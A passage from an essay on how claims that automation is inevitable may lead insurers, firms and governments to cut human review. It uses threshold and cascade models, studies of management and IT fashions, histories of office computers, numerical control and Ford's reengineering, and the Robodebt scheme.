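The sociologist Mark Granovetter described threshold models of this kind in 1978. In this example, the same ten insurers, with the same preferences, can end up with either one agent or ten between them. Someone who counted the agents afterward could not tell how much each insurer had wanted one.

Claims of inevitability are forecasts, and they can have a stronger effect than the magazine's error. If insurers act on the number of adopters they expect, and they believe a forecast that everyone will adopt, all ten thresholds are met at once. The forecast then comes true, although only one insurer would have bought without it. The forecast would have been redundant if one of the two insurers waiting for two adopters had needed only one, because all ten would then have bought anyway. If both had needed four, the magazine's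 error would have changed nothing. Nobody can observe the thresholds in advance, so a forecast that came before a wave of purchases didn't necessarily cause it.

The model's insurers consider how many others have adopted agents, but not how the agents performed, whereas real managers hear about a rival's disaster. *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* argues that bandwagons are likely when the gains from an innovation are hard to quantify, and gives downsizing as an example. The benefits of human review are also hard to measure. The insurer sees the saving from cutting six examiners in its next budget, but it may never see the wrong payments they would have caught.

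Insurers can also misread an accurate count. Vendors usually announce that a customer has bought an agent, but they say much less often whether the customer's examiners still approve payments. If a magazine correctly reported ten purchases, a reader at another insurer could wrongly conclude that ten insurers had stopped using examiners to check payments. If that reader's company then dropped the check, it would be the first to do so, and other insurers would have a real example to copy.

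### Tests in company data

If organizations adopt popular techniques for legitimacy, adopters should gain in reputation even when they don't gain in profit. In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) tested this on 100 of the largest industrial corporations in the United States. They studied three techniques popular in the early 1990s: quality programs, work teams and employee empowerment. For each company, they counted the press articles that mentioned it together with one of the techniques. They adjusted this count for company size in one measure and for total press coverage in another.

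Press coverage might reflect public relations more than practice, so Staw and Epstein added a measure of what companies had actually done. George Easton and Sherry Jarrell had earlier interviewed managers at 176 companies that appeared to have total quality management (TQM), a company-wide program for improving quality. They rejected 53 of them (30 percent) because the effort was inadequate. These companies had the outward signs of a program without much of the substance, and their share is a rough indication of how common such decoupling can be. Of Staw and Epstein's 100 companies, 36 were on Easton and Jarrell's final list of serious users.

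Neither the press measures nor serious use of TQM predicted any improvement in financial performance over three to five years, and companies that got a larger share of their 1994 coverage for these techniques performed worse in 1995. However, in *Fortune* magazine's survey of executives and financial analysts, companies with serious TQM programs scored about 0.35 points higher on reputation in 1995 than other companies with the same earlier reputation, performance and size. The average score was 6.67, and the difference was moderate, at about 40 percent of the standard deviation between companies. Press coverage raised reputation further, even among companies with the same record on TQM. The respondents gave companies associated with the techniques better marks for innovation and management but not for financial soundness.

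Chief executives' salaries and bonuses also rose when the press linked their companies with the techniques, and when the companies had used TQM seriously, but their long-term pay did not. Staw and Epstein point out that companies usually tie long-term pay to performance targets, so boards seem to have rewarded fashion mainly where they had discretion over pay.

Staw and Epstein used one-tailed tests for reputation, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. With the stricter two-tailed test, the results for TQM and for the size-adjusted press count would still hold, but two of the three long-run results for the share of coverage would not. The lack of a profit effect may also be because many companies improved their products at once, so that customers got most of the benefit and no company earned more. Staw and Epstein accept that American product quality probably did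 improve in those years. Still, if refusing to follow had been dangerous, one would expect companies outside the TQM list to have fallen behind financially, and they didn't.

In *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, Wang (2010) studied 109 companies from the *Fortune* 500 lists of 1994 to 2003 and eight technologies that had been fashionable, including e-commerce, data warehouses and ERP. When the number of articles mentioning a company together with a rising technology went up by 1 percent, the company's reputation score was 0.52 percent higher the next year, and its chief executive's salary and bonus were 0.27 percent higher. The reputation effect appeared even at companies that had not invested in the technology.

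Each $1 million invested in fashionable technology was associated with about $45,000 more in pay for the chief executive the next year, regardless of the company's performance, and with a reputation score 0.66 points higher on a scale of 1 to 10. The reputation figure can't hold over a wide range, since at that rate $14 million would take a company from the bottom of the scale to the top. Companies that invested more than their peers performed worse the following year but better by the third year. Press mentions without investment made no difference to performance.

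In both studies, following a fashion did more in the short run for reputation and executive pay than for performance. By the third year, the companies in Wang's study that had invested in the technologies were ahead financially as well. Wang notes that most of the eight technologies became part of ordinary work after the excitement passed, whereas many companies abandoned fashionable management techniques and had little to show for them. AI agents probably belong with the technologies, given how quickly they have improved, so an insurer that bought one because it was fashionable may benefit from it in three years. But neither study recorded whether companies kept people to check the new systems, so we can learn little about the examiners from either study.

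Wang also found that companies gained no reputation from technologies that were past their peak in press coverage. A data warehouse doesn't become less useful when journalists lose interest in it, so outside judges apparently responded to fashion as well as usefulness. But well-run companies may both invest early and earn admiration for other reasons.

### Evidence from the AI boom

Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, analyzed the language of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. They found that, among publicly traded US companies, growth in capital spending and research funding had come entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI. Optimism about AI may have led these companies to invest. It is equally consistent with the finding that their executives had good opportunities and therefore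 both spoke well of AI and spent money on it.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares large US companies from 2016 to 2025 and finds that revenue per employee isn't uniformly higher at those with deeper AI adoption. One possible reason is that the gains had not yet arrived, which would match Wang's delay of about three years. Another is that outside the technology sector, companies with less productive staff may be more likely to find AI attractive in the first place.

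The study most closely related to job cuts is by Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes their work on millions of employee reviews, thousands of corporate financial reports, and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. The project covers more than 3,200 firms, according to the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*.

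Ma reports that announcements of AI investment and of job cuts attributed to AI rose together. Some companies cut staff before they invested, to free up money. AI can't yet have replaced the employees in those companies, so the timing of the cuts is better explained by expected savings or a need for cash than by proven results. But the two kinds of announcement may have risen together only because companies talked more about AI every year. Ma gives no effect sizes for the link.

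The average stock return around the layoff announcements was close to zero, although shares in a few companies, such as the payments firm Block, jumped. This weakens the argument that firms attribute cuts to AI because investors generally like it. Managers may still expect a reward, and Ma believes that they do.

Ma's team also compared how managers and employees talk about AI. Managers were consistently optimistic in about 10,000 earnings calls, but their optimism had no significant relationship with productivity. Employees' opinions of AI were significantly related to productivity, and those opinions became much more negative after AI layoffs. Ma concludes that fear for their jobs makes employees less productive with AI. That may be right, but employees might also resent AI projects because their company is struggling. The result for managers is more relevant to fashion, since managers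 who were optimistic because they had seen good results should be more optimistic at companies with good results.

Ma accepts much of the premise, though he thinks it does great harm in practice. "We cannot delay the AI adoption," he said in a Miami Herald interview, but he attributed the layoffs to managers' beliefs and the strategies they choose.

None of these figures covers reputation or executive pay, so the AI boom still lacks a test like Staw and Epstein's. There is some evidence of decoupling, however. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) reports that 27.5 percent of employee reviews mentioning AI were negative at companies where leaders' talk about AI ran ahead of what they had carried out, compared with 12.6 percent where talk and execution were both strong and 7.2 percent where execution led. Employees can evidently tell the difference, though people who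 post reviews online may not be typical. Distrust of leaders for other reasons could also affect what they write about AI. In a separate report on more than 500,000 reviews, HR Dive gives average leadership ratings of 2.04 out of 5 from employees who were negative about AI and 3.34 from those who were positive, a wider gap than for pay or work-life balance.

### What the theory predicts for human review

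An insurer's investors and vendors expect it to automate with AI, while its regulators and customers expect a person to be in charge. If Meyer and Rowan are right, the insurer will try to satisfy both groups by buying the AI agent and keeping the examiners' approval in its manual, while letting the actual checking shrink. The theory predicts nominal review wherever outsiders ask about human review but can't see it happen. Where outsiders don't ask, the insurer has no reason to maintain nominal review and can remove the step openly.

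Cost cutting would often produce the same result, because a company that only wants to save money will also keep the cheapest review the law allows. Unlike a cost cutter, an insurer that wants to look modern might also pay for something that saves nothing, such as an agent whose work the examiners quietly redo.

The theory also predicts that organizations that adopted an agent for legitimacy will be reluctant to measure how often examiners change a payment or how long they spend on a claim. A good examiner produces a list of the agent's mistakes, which embarrasses whoever bought the agent. These organizations should also be quick to drop checks that keep finding problems, whereas if the agent had become good enough, we would expect them to drop checks that rarely find any. An insurer that has kept logs of its corrections could use them to tell these cases apart.

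Decoupling can also hide review that still exists. A company may announce that it settles claims automatically while its employees keep checking the claim photographs because they feel responsible for the result. Meyer and Rowan's description of committed employees who make things work backstage suggests that this could be common. Policies and press releases would then overstate how much review companies have removed. The remaining review would also be fragile, because companies don't budget for work they officially no longer do.

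These effects should be clearest where results are hard to judge, such as in hiring or social services. An insurer's overpayments eventually show up in its accounts, which limits how long it can ignore a bad agent. Timing should also matter. Staw and Epstein cite earlier research in which technical needs helped explain who adopted an innovation early but explained less about later adopters. If dropping human review spreads in the same way, the first insurers to do it will have studied their error rates, but later ones will mostly be following their example.

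### When copying makes sense

Imitation is often reasonable, though much of this theory makes it sound foolish. Testing an agent takes time and money, and when a rival buys an agent after testing it, the purchase is evidence that the agent is good. Suppose that an insurer thinks the agent is equally likely to be good or bad, and that any insurer's private trial gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. If one rival runs a trial and buys, the chance that the agent is good rises to 70 percent. If a second rival does so independently, it rises to about 84 percent (0.7² divided by 0.7² + 0.3²). An insurer that saw both purchases but whose own trial went badly should still think it 70 percent likely that the agent is good, and could reasonably buy it despite that result.

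But if the second rival merely copied the first, its purchase adds no information, and the chance that the agent is good stays at 70 percent. The same is true if nine rivals copied the first. Economists call this an informational cascade, in which each firm acts sensibly on what it sees but the whole industry relies on a single trial. Ten independent trials with good results would have made it almost certain that the agent is good. An outside observer sees ten purchases in either case, so a firm deciding whether to follow needs to know how many of the ten ran their own trials.

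Waiting can also hurt a company. In Wang's study, companies that invested did worse at first and better by the third year, so a company that started three years late could have spent those years behind. Legitimacy also has practical value, because a company that looks modern may find it easier to raise money or recruit. Staw and Epstein make this point and say their data can't show whether companies follow fashions deliberately or without thinking.

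These arguments support buying the agent more strongly than removing the examiners. A rival's purchase is some evidence that the agent works, but weak evidence that it works without anyone checking it, because the rival may have kept its examiners and the quality of its payments may depend on them. An insurer can also buy the agent early and remove its examiners later, and still gain most of the experience it would miss by waiting to buy.

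Companies may also end up alike without copying anyone. Leonardi and Barley (2008), in *Materiality and change*, argue that researchers had spent too long showing that one technology can have different results in different organizations, and should ask why different organizations often get similar results. One reason may be what the technology lets people do. They describe car-crash simulation software that gives engineers images no physical test could produce, and engineering firms might all adopt it for that reason. Similarly, if the leading automated claims agent pays by default and makes it awkward to insert an approval step, insurers that use it may lose the step one after another without copying each other. Leonardi and Barley deny that this makes the outcome inevitable, since people design the software and can redesign it or refuse to use it.

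To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need dated records from many companies showing when each bought a system, when it reduced human review, what its own trials had found, and what it knew about its rivals. If a company copies others for information, it should give more weight to rivals with similar claims and known results, and stop or reverse when those rivals report serious errors. If it copies for reputation, it should follow prestigious firms and press coverage, and start with the changes that outsiders can see. If the software itself causes the loss of review, review should disappear at companies that use the same product and survive at equally fashionable companies that use a different one.

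If insurers that read a mistaken report like the trade magazine's dropped review, and similar insurers that missed it did not, the report must have influenced the decision, because the agent was the same for all of them. This would not show why they followed the report, since it could mislead insurers that were weighing the evidence as easily as those that were following a fashion. Their response to the correction would be more informative. Insurers that had relied on the report as evidence would have a reason to reconsider, while those that had wanted to keep up appearances would care mainly about whether their own customers and investors had seen the correction.

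## Earlier waves of automation: computers, machine tools and reengineering

Few companies now buying AI agents will show outsiders their board minutes or trial results. Historians of earlier automation have had better sources, including an internal IBM market analysis, an inventor's files and engineers' memories. They and other writers have described three episodes in detail: the first office computers, automatic machine tools, and the "reengineering" of the 1990s. In each, promoters told companies that they had little real choice and expected the new system to need fewer people supervising the work.

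### Office computers in the 1950s

*The Chromium-Plated Tabulator* (Haigh, 2001) examines how large American corporations bought their first computers for payroll, billing and similar work. Until then they had used punched card machines, which sorted and totaled records stored as holes in cards. Computer makers, consultants and "systems men" (specialists in redesigning office procedures) promised a second industrial revolution. Many systems men were efficiency experts turned computer consultants, according to Ensmenger (2010), and office workers generally feared such experts.

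In 1953 W. B. Worthington, a systems expert at Hughes Aircraft, wrote that managers would need about five years to learn to use computers, and that the first company in each industry to operate in milliseconds would "run rings around" its competitors. By this reasoning, most companies had to start at once, because waiting for evidence risked giving a rival that lead. Haigh finds little evidence that companies that waited until about 1960 suffered for it.

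Companies ordered hundreds of computers before anyone could show that the machines saved money. By February 1955 IBM had orders for 99 of its large administrative machines, though it admitted in a market analysis that there was very little experience to prove their worth. That year a Harvard researcher estimated that no more than two or three business computers were in full operation. The hardware for a large installation cost about $2 million. Haigh calls such an order an act of pure faith. That is a little strong, because an order held a company's place in the queue and could be cancelled later.

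Haigh doubts that copying explains these orders, since it can't explain how the rush began. He points to the feasibility study, in which a committee compared the cost of a computer with the wages and card machines it would save. The figures were largely guesses, though the process looked like any other investment decision. Estimates of how long a program would run were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. Committees treated programming as a single expense, but it kept growing. In 1956 Howard Levin, using the optimistic estimates of the time, calculated that buying a computer made sense if it stayed useful for ten years but not if it lasted five. Transistor machines made the whole first generation obsolete by the end of the decade.

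The committees also had reasons to recommend buying a computer. Their members had spent months or years learning about computers and could expect to run the new department. Executives usually asked them whether to buy a computer rather than how to improve the office, so cheaper options such as better procedures got little attention. IBM gave priority for training and for practice time on its own machines to customers who had already ordered, which made it hard to finish a thorough study before ordering.

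Computer promoters expected human checking to shrink drastically. Richard Sprague, who ran sales for a small computer manufacturer, told punched card supervisors in 1953 that a computer could do the work of everyone in their departments, including the head, and would never drop a card or stop for a cigarette. He assumed that a programmer could write down every exception that operators and supervisors handled by judgment.

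That proved much harder than he thought. A large installation needed about 11 operators to cover three shifts. Keypunch operators often entered each record twice to verify it. General Electric (GE), whose payroll computer was the most famous in the country, ended up employing three clerks to sort the printed paychecks because machine time was too valuable to use for sorting. Later studies found that companies could do without at most a quarter of the clerks in an automated area, and sometimes none, because the work was less routine than planners had assumed.

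Some informal checking may still have disappeared. A clerk who copies a form will notice a missing date or an absurd amount, whereas a program catches only the errors it was written to detect. Nobody seems to have counted the mistakes that clerks caught this way, so their loss would not have appeared in a feasibility study.

Most of the early installations cost far more than they saved, but this did little to weaken the forecast. In 1958 *Business Week* described the companies' troubles at length and still called the revolution "inevitable". In the following decade, according to *Inventing Information Systems* (Haigh, 2011), academics, consultants, vendors and journalists promoted a "totally integrated management information system" as the destiny of corporate computing. The idea grew out of the systems men's frustrated hopes.

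Haigh concludes that it has been wiser for companies to learn from others' mistakes with administrative technology than to adopt it first. He was writing in 2001 about technologies that changed offices slowly. AI improves much faster, so waiting may hurt a company more than it did in 1955. But a company that hears Worthington's argument today could at least check what happened to the firms that ignored him.

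### Machine tools and the machinist

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal to shape. Traditionally, machinists steered them by hand, watching and listening, and corrected the cut as they worked. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to run these machines from a tape. David Noble, a historian of technology, asked why one of these methods almost disappeared in an essay, *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979), and a 1984 book, reprinted as *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011).

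| | Record-playback | Numerical control |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the program | A machinist, who makes the first part while a tape records the machine's movements | A programmer, who turns the drawing into numerical instructions |
| When errors come to light | While the machinist is making the first part | When someone tries out the finished tape on the machine |
| What it can cut | Anything a machinist can cut by hand or by tracing a pattern | Also complex shapes that need movement along up to five axes |
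| What it requires | No computer or programming language | Trained programmers and, for complex parts, a large computer |

GE and a few smaller companies developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. Numerical control began with John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated the first machine in 1952. Industry showed little interest, and by 1955 only one manufacturer had put its own money into the technology. That year, when the only complete machine was in the MIT laboratory, promoters got the US Air Force to change the specifications in its budget for stockpiling machine tools. The Air Force then paid for more than 100 numerically controlled machines in its contractors' factories, including installation and maintenance. Between 1949 and 1959 the military spent at least $62 million on the technology.

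Noble gives several reasons why record-playback lost. The Air Force wanted parts for fast aircraft, and neither record-playback nor hand methods could produce them. Numerical control promised larger savings on templates, on special equipment for holding the metal, and on skilled labor. The subsidy attracted manufacturers and buyers. Managers also wanted control of the shop floor, where machinists held back output, partly to protect their piece rates and jobs. In 1946 machinists had led the biggest strike in GE's history.

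The engineers Noble interviewed spoke openly about control. One recalled a visitor to a record-playback demonstration asking for a machine that would do "what we say, not what we do". A GE consulting engineer said that numerical control put the process firmly in management's hands, "and why shouldn't we have it?" The desire for control is a rival explanation to cost cutting, because managers may take decisions away from workers for the sake of authority even when it saves no money. Noble emphasizes it mainly because other accounts leave it out, which is a fair reason to write about it but doesn't show that it mattered more than other motives.

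People invoked inevitability less in making the decision than in explaining it later. Engineers did regard record-playback as quaint, because it kept a human skill they expected the automatic factory to do without. MIT's Donald Hunt dismissed it in passing as "not successful" in an early history of numerical control. Noble calls this way of thinking Darwinian. People assume that engineers pick the soundest designs, businesses pick the practical ones among them and the market eliminates the mistakes. They conclude that whatever survives must have been best, but in this case the Air Force had created the market.

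The promoters of record-playback also wanted fewer skilled workers. They believed that once a machinist had made a tape, unskilled people could load and unload the machine. But record-playback did leave the machinist with more say. In a 1968 study for Britain's Trades Union Congress, Erik Christenson found six record-playback machines in use, and the machinists who worked with them had kept their pay scale and control of the process. Six machines are too few to show that this would have lasted.

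Manufacturers still needed machinists after they adopted numerical control. Cutting tools wore down, castings varied and tapes contained mistakes, so operators had to intervene repeatedly to get accurate parts. Many manufacturers first put unskilled people on the machines, quickly saw their error and upgraded the job. Operators also used the speed dials to set their own pace, and in many shops every dial stood at 70 or 80 percent of the programmed speed. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 percent. Others locked the dials and then had trouble producing usable parts.

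Numerical control also spread much more slowly than forecasters in the late 1950s had predicted. By the late 1970s, less than 2 percent of American machine tools used it. The forecasters were right that it would spread, since computer-controlled machines later became standard, but a manager who had planned staffing around their dates would have been short of machinists for decades.

Noble's comparison of two factories is his best evidence that managers still had a choice after buying the machines. The GE plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, and a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, employed about the same number of people, made similar products and used the same types of computerized machine tools. At Lynn, operators were not allowed to edit programs, and if a programming fault stopped a machine at night, it was likely to stand idle until morning. At Kongsberg, operators routinely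 changed the programs, and a programmer approved the corrected tape before it went into the library. The Norwegian factory had a powerful union with its own specialist in computer systems. Noble says that the arrangement was unusual even in Norway, so it shows that the machines allowed operators to edit programs, but not that most employers would choose to let them.

Historians disagreed about the book, according to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*. In *Science*, the labor historian David Brody attacked the book as dogmatic. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but objected that the book neglected chronology and economic explanations. Carroll Pursell predicted that it would become a classic. A specialist in numerical control wrote to *The New York Review of Books* that Noble's argument "just does not work" for the machine tool industry.

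The economic objection is the most serious. An aircraft company that fully trusted its machinists would still have needed numerical control for the most complicated parts. But Noble estimates that a human machinist could do more than 90 percent of metalworking, and the objection is weaker for that work. The argument is harder to settle because important Air Force records were destroyed before Noble began his research, leaving no account of the largest buyer's own reasons.

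### Reengineering and the Ford example

By 1990 large companies had used computers for more than thirty years, often to speed up procedures designed for paper. In *Reengineering Work* (1990), Michael Hammer, a former MIT computer scientist who ran a consulting firm, told companies to abandon those procedures and design new ones from scratch. He called this an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result, but wrote that most companies had "no choice but to muster the courage to do it". If the result was uncertain, some companies presumably had good reason to decline.

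His most famous example was Ford's accounts payable department, which employed more than 500 people in North America. In the early 1980s, with the car industry in a depression, Ford planned to cut the department by about 20 percent. Then its managers looked at Mazda, where five people did the same work. After adjusting for Mazda's smaller size, they concluded that Ford's department was five times as large as it should be.

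Under the old system, clerks compared the purchase order, a record of what had arrived, and the supplier's invoice. They had to match 14 items before paying, and they spent most of their time on cases where the documents disagreed. Under the new system, a buyer enters the order in a database. When the goods arrive, a clerk on the dock looks up the order and accepts the delivery or sends it back. The computer matches three items and prepares the check, and the supplier sends no invoice. Ford cut staff by 75 percent where it introduced this system.

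Ford moved part of the human check to the dock and prevented many of the disagreements that its clerks used to sort out. This was better than having fewer clerks investigate the same number of problems. But the invoice had been evidence from outside the company. Without it, if a buyer entered too high a price, Ford's records would still agree with one another, and the overpaid supplier would have little reason to complain. Hammer reports that Ford's financial information became more accurate but gives no error rates.

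The reengineering movement also could not have caused Ford's decision, because Hammer coined the word "reengineering" in 1987, according to strategy+business' *Revisiting Reengineering*, several years after Ford had begun looking for savings. Ford wanted lower costs and set a more ambitious goal after seeing a competitor's figures. Consultants then used the result to persuade others.

#### When a check costs more than it saves

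Hammer asked why a manager had to sign every request for supplies, and suggested that the manager might look only at those above $500. At one manufacturer, cheap and unimportant items made up about 35 percent of orders, and the purchasing process often cost more than the goods. The company in effect replaced prior approval with a later audit by letting departments order from approved suppliers with a bank card and comparing the card records with its accounts at the end of each month.

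Hammer and the consultant James Champy turned this into a general principle in their 1993 bestseller, *Reengineering the Corporation*, which called for fewer checks and controls. A textbook chapter, *Business process re-engineering*, illustrates their approach with a team that asks whether it needs to check customers' credit at all, rather than how to check it faster.

The economic argument is sound. Suppose a share p of orders contain an error, a reviewer catches a share q of those errors, each error costs L, and each check costs c. A check pays for itself if pqL is greater than c. If 2 percent of orders contain an error, the reviewer catches half of them, and a check costs $30, then checking pays for itself only if an error costs more than $3,000.

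The calculation can undervalue the check in two ways. People may order carefully because they expect someone to review the order, in which case p rises once the check is gone. A reviewer who catches one small error also sometimes discovers a fault that affects thousands of other cases, so the check is worth more than the amount on the form.

Hammer's critics accepted part of his argument. *The Hocus-Pocus of Reengineering* (Strassmann, 1994) compared Hammer to a revolutionary and collected his threats, including one to run over managers who did not get on the train. But Strassmann also described a government agency that spent $10.05 to issue each paycheck, compared with $1.67 at a local company, because so many offices handled it. He approved of a plan to take the controller out of the sequence. He objected to Hammer's method, and wanted the people who did the work to chart it first, which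 would give them a chance to explain what a step was for before anyone removed it.

Reengineering could also give some employees more authority. The insurer Mutual Benefit Life had passed each application through as many as 30 steps and 19 people. It replaced most of them with case managers, who used software to handle an application from beginning to end. They asked a senior underwriter or a doctor for advice only in difficult cases. The usual wait fell from 5 to 25 days to 2 to 5 days. A person still made the decision, with more freedom than before, but fewer colleagues could notice a mistake.

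#### The later verdicts

By 1994, 69 percent of *Fortune* 500 companies had a reengineering project, according to the Lean Enterprise Institute's *The Reengineering Is Coming*, which promotes a different approach to process improvement. It adds that 18 of the 25 biggest downsizings of 1993 were at companies that were reengineering. That is 72 percent, about what one would expect if reengineering had made no difference to which companies cut the most jobs.

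The often repeated failure rate is no more reliable. strategy+business writes that at least 70 percent of projects made things worse, while the Lean Enterprise Institute writes that the same share failed or made things worse. These claims differ because a project that saves less than its sponsors promised has failed in one sense without doing any harm.

Thomas Davenport, who helped found the reengineering movement, told strategy+business that the telephone company Pacific Bell announced 10,000 layoffs through reengineering when it was nowhere near knowing how many people its new processes would need. The company therefore can't have based the number on how well those processes worked. It may have believed that reengineering was unavoidable, or just wanted the savings. Davenport writes in *Why It's Hard to Redesign Work Processes with AI* that several other companies he knew claimed to be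 reengineering but "were really just laying off people", and he thinks companies are now doing the same with AI.

Starting in 1995, Hammer, Champy and Davenport all publicly apologized for having forgotten about people, by which they meant employees. They hardly mentioned the loss of checks. In *Reengineering Effectiveness and the Redesign of Organizational Control*, a case study of Singapore's tax authority, Sia and Neo (1997) complained that few people had paid attention to the reduction of checks and controls amid the publicity about reengineering. They warned that this neglect could expose a redesigned system to excessive risk. So reengineering, the movement that argued most openly for less checking, left little evidence of what happened when companies followed its advice.

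### Choosing less human control or justifying it

Claims that automation was inevitable probably had their greatest effect on companies' first computer orders, because buyers had little else to go on. But those companies were not choosing between computers with and without human checks, and much of the checking continued after they bought the computers.

There was such a choice with machine tools, and the Air Force's money and technical requirements were probably enough to decide it for aircraft parts. For ordinary parts, the belief that record-playback was outdated may have mattered more. GE never really marketed its system, and the owner of Gisholt, one of the smaller developers, shelved another that machinists could have used on the shop floor. Small workshops therefore never got to choose whether to use record-playback.

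At Ford, the claim of inevitability came after the decision, which was made to save money, and helped to promote it. The claim may have had more influence at the companies that followed, since an executive who believes there is no alternative has little reason to wait for a finished design before announcing layoffs.

Technology and Society quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who argue that even if technology does not drive history, influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. The rush to order computers supports their argument. But none of the three episodes shows that this belief led a company to choose the option with less human oversight when money, technical requirements or a wish for control were not also factors.

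The clerks and machinists who stayed did so mostly because the machines produced bad output without them. Their example is not reassuring, because the owner of an AI agent that makes few visible mistakes gets no such reminder that people are needed. Employees who want to keep a check on the agent will have to argue for it on other grounds.

### The bias toward remembered episodes

People remember these episodes partly because they involved grand promises, strikes or public apologies. Historians had much less to write about when a company left its machinists in charge, or stopped requiring a useless signature and lost nothing. Promoters also select their cases. strategy+business criticizes the reengineers for picking companies where redesign seemed to work and drawing lessons from them without asking why it worked there and not elsewhere.

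Suppose that 100 companies hear that automation is inevitable and ten of them drop human review. A good history of those ten can show how it happened and can sometimes rule out a cause, as the dates do at Ford. To show that the claim made removal more likely, one would also need to know about the other 90 and about similar companies that never heard the claim. Smith observed that there was no comparable scholarship to measure Noble's book against, and according to Technology and Culture, this might still have been true in 2011.

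Companies' own archives may not show whether new machines earned what their buyers promised. Noble found that firms rarely checked, since nobody wanted to document a mistake and the machine was already installed.

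## Official inquiries: Robodebt and Michigan's unemployment system

Companies can usually keep records of their mistakes private, but an inquiry, an auditor or a court sometimes forces a government to hand over its records. This happened with two systems for policing welfare payments. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayment of benefits between 2015 and 2019, and the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) accused unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015.

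Robodebt's central calculation was a division, and MiDAS applied rules that people had written, so neither system was AI in the modern sense. The two cases are good evidence of why public agencies stop checking a computer's decisions, though poor evidence of what AI can do. Competition can't be the reason in either case, since neither agency had a rival.

### Income averaging

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had only a total from each employer, for a period that could be the whole financial year. Under income averaging, the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, divided this total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's actual earnings for each fortnight.

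Suppose a casual warehouse worker earns A$1,500 a fortnight from July to December and claims no benefit. From January to June, the worker has no work, truthfully reports no income, and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under simplified rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight. The employer reports A$19,500 for the financial year, which in Australia starts in July.

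1. The system divides A$19,500 by 26 fortnights and gets A$750.
2. It assumes that the worker earned A$750 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, and hid it.
3. It calculates an overpayment of half of A$650, or A$325, for each of those fortnights.
4. It bills the worker for 13 times A$325, which is A$4,225, and can add a 10 percent penalty.

The worker owes nothing. If the employer had reported the exact dates, averaging would have put all the wages in the first half of the year and produced no debt. But even with exact dates, averaging can produce a false debt for someone whose shifts vary from one fortnight to the next. It is accurate for people with steady wages, and it can miss a real debt if someone earned more than usual while on benefit.

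### The checks that officers used to make

DHS compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, and it treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Each year compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files with the strongest signs of overpayment, according to the overview by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the figure was right.

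| | Before 2015 | Pilot and manual version, 2015 | Online system, from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks into a discrepancy | An officer checks the file and contacts the recipient | Employees handle the case | The recipient has to explain it online |
| Evidence from the employer | The officer demands detailed pay records if the discrepancy remains | DHS can rely on the tax data alone | DHS can rely on the tax data alone |
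| If the recipient does nothing | The officer can still get the facts from the employer | DHS raises a debt | The system averages the income and raises a debt |

DHS therefore stopped requiring the most important evidence before it replaced the employees who handled the cases. In 2015 those employees could already raise a debt without an employer's confirmation. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a 2017 report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, dates the automation of their work to July 2016. The July release was limited, but in September DHS began sending 20,000 letters a week, the same as the number of files officers had reviewed in a year.

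DHS left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters to make people respond online. It had reason to expect that many would not respond at all, because only about 40 percent had made contact in the 2015 pilots. Some letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former welfare recipients no longer opened. By late January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

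### Savings and modernization

The idea came from DHS's compliance branch. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, traces the proposal through internal emails. In April 2014 Jason Ryman, a director in the branch, questioned the need to "seek additional verification" of data from a trusted source, and asked for other data with "big bang application". That June he noted in a minute that departmental policy allowed averaging only as a last resort. He hoped to change the policy through the government's "de-regulation agenda".

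These papers repeatedly make claims about modernization. A draft from December 2014 promised "a digital approach" and described asking people for fewer documents as deregulation. Ryman's staff also prepared a spreadsheet of deregulation benefits, so they could present the removal of a check as an achievement apart from any money it saved.

But the expected savings soon became the scheme's main appeal. In November 2014 Mark Withnell, the manager responsible for the compliance branch, expected it to save close to A$1 billion over four years. By January 2015 the estimate was A$1.2 billion, which, according to a brief for ministers, would more than cover the cost of all the other proposals. The government announced the scheme in its May budget as the largest part of a package that would save A$1.7 billion over five years.

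DHS could not have reached these figures with the old checks. It planned to process 866,857 discrepancies in four years. At 20,000 a year, officers would have needed more than 43 years. The January estimate also required an average of nearly A$1,400 per file, although officers had already reviewed the most likely overpayments. The Royal Commission concluded that keeping DHS employees out of the process was critical to the predicted savings.

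In their emails and drafts from 2014 and January 2015, officials rarely made the argument that automation was coming anyway. A new payroll reporting system, which would soon provide exact fortnightly earnings, was even a reason to wait. Catherine Halbert of the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, objected that averaging went in the opposite direction. The new system could not have settled debts from 2010 to 2013, but her objection shows that someone could oppose the scheme because they expected technical progress.

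The government publicly denied that anything had changed. The paper that went to Cabinet falsely said that DHS would assess income as before, and ministers repeated this when complaints grew in 2017. If the government had been arguing that automation was inevitable, it would have promoted the change instead of denying it.

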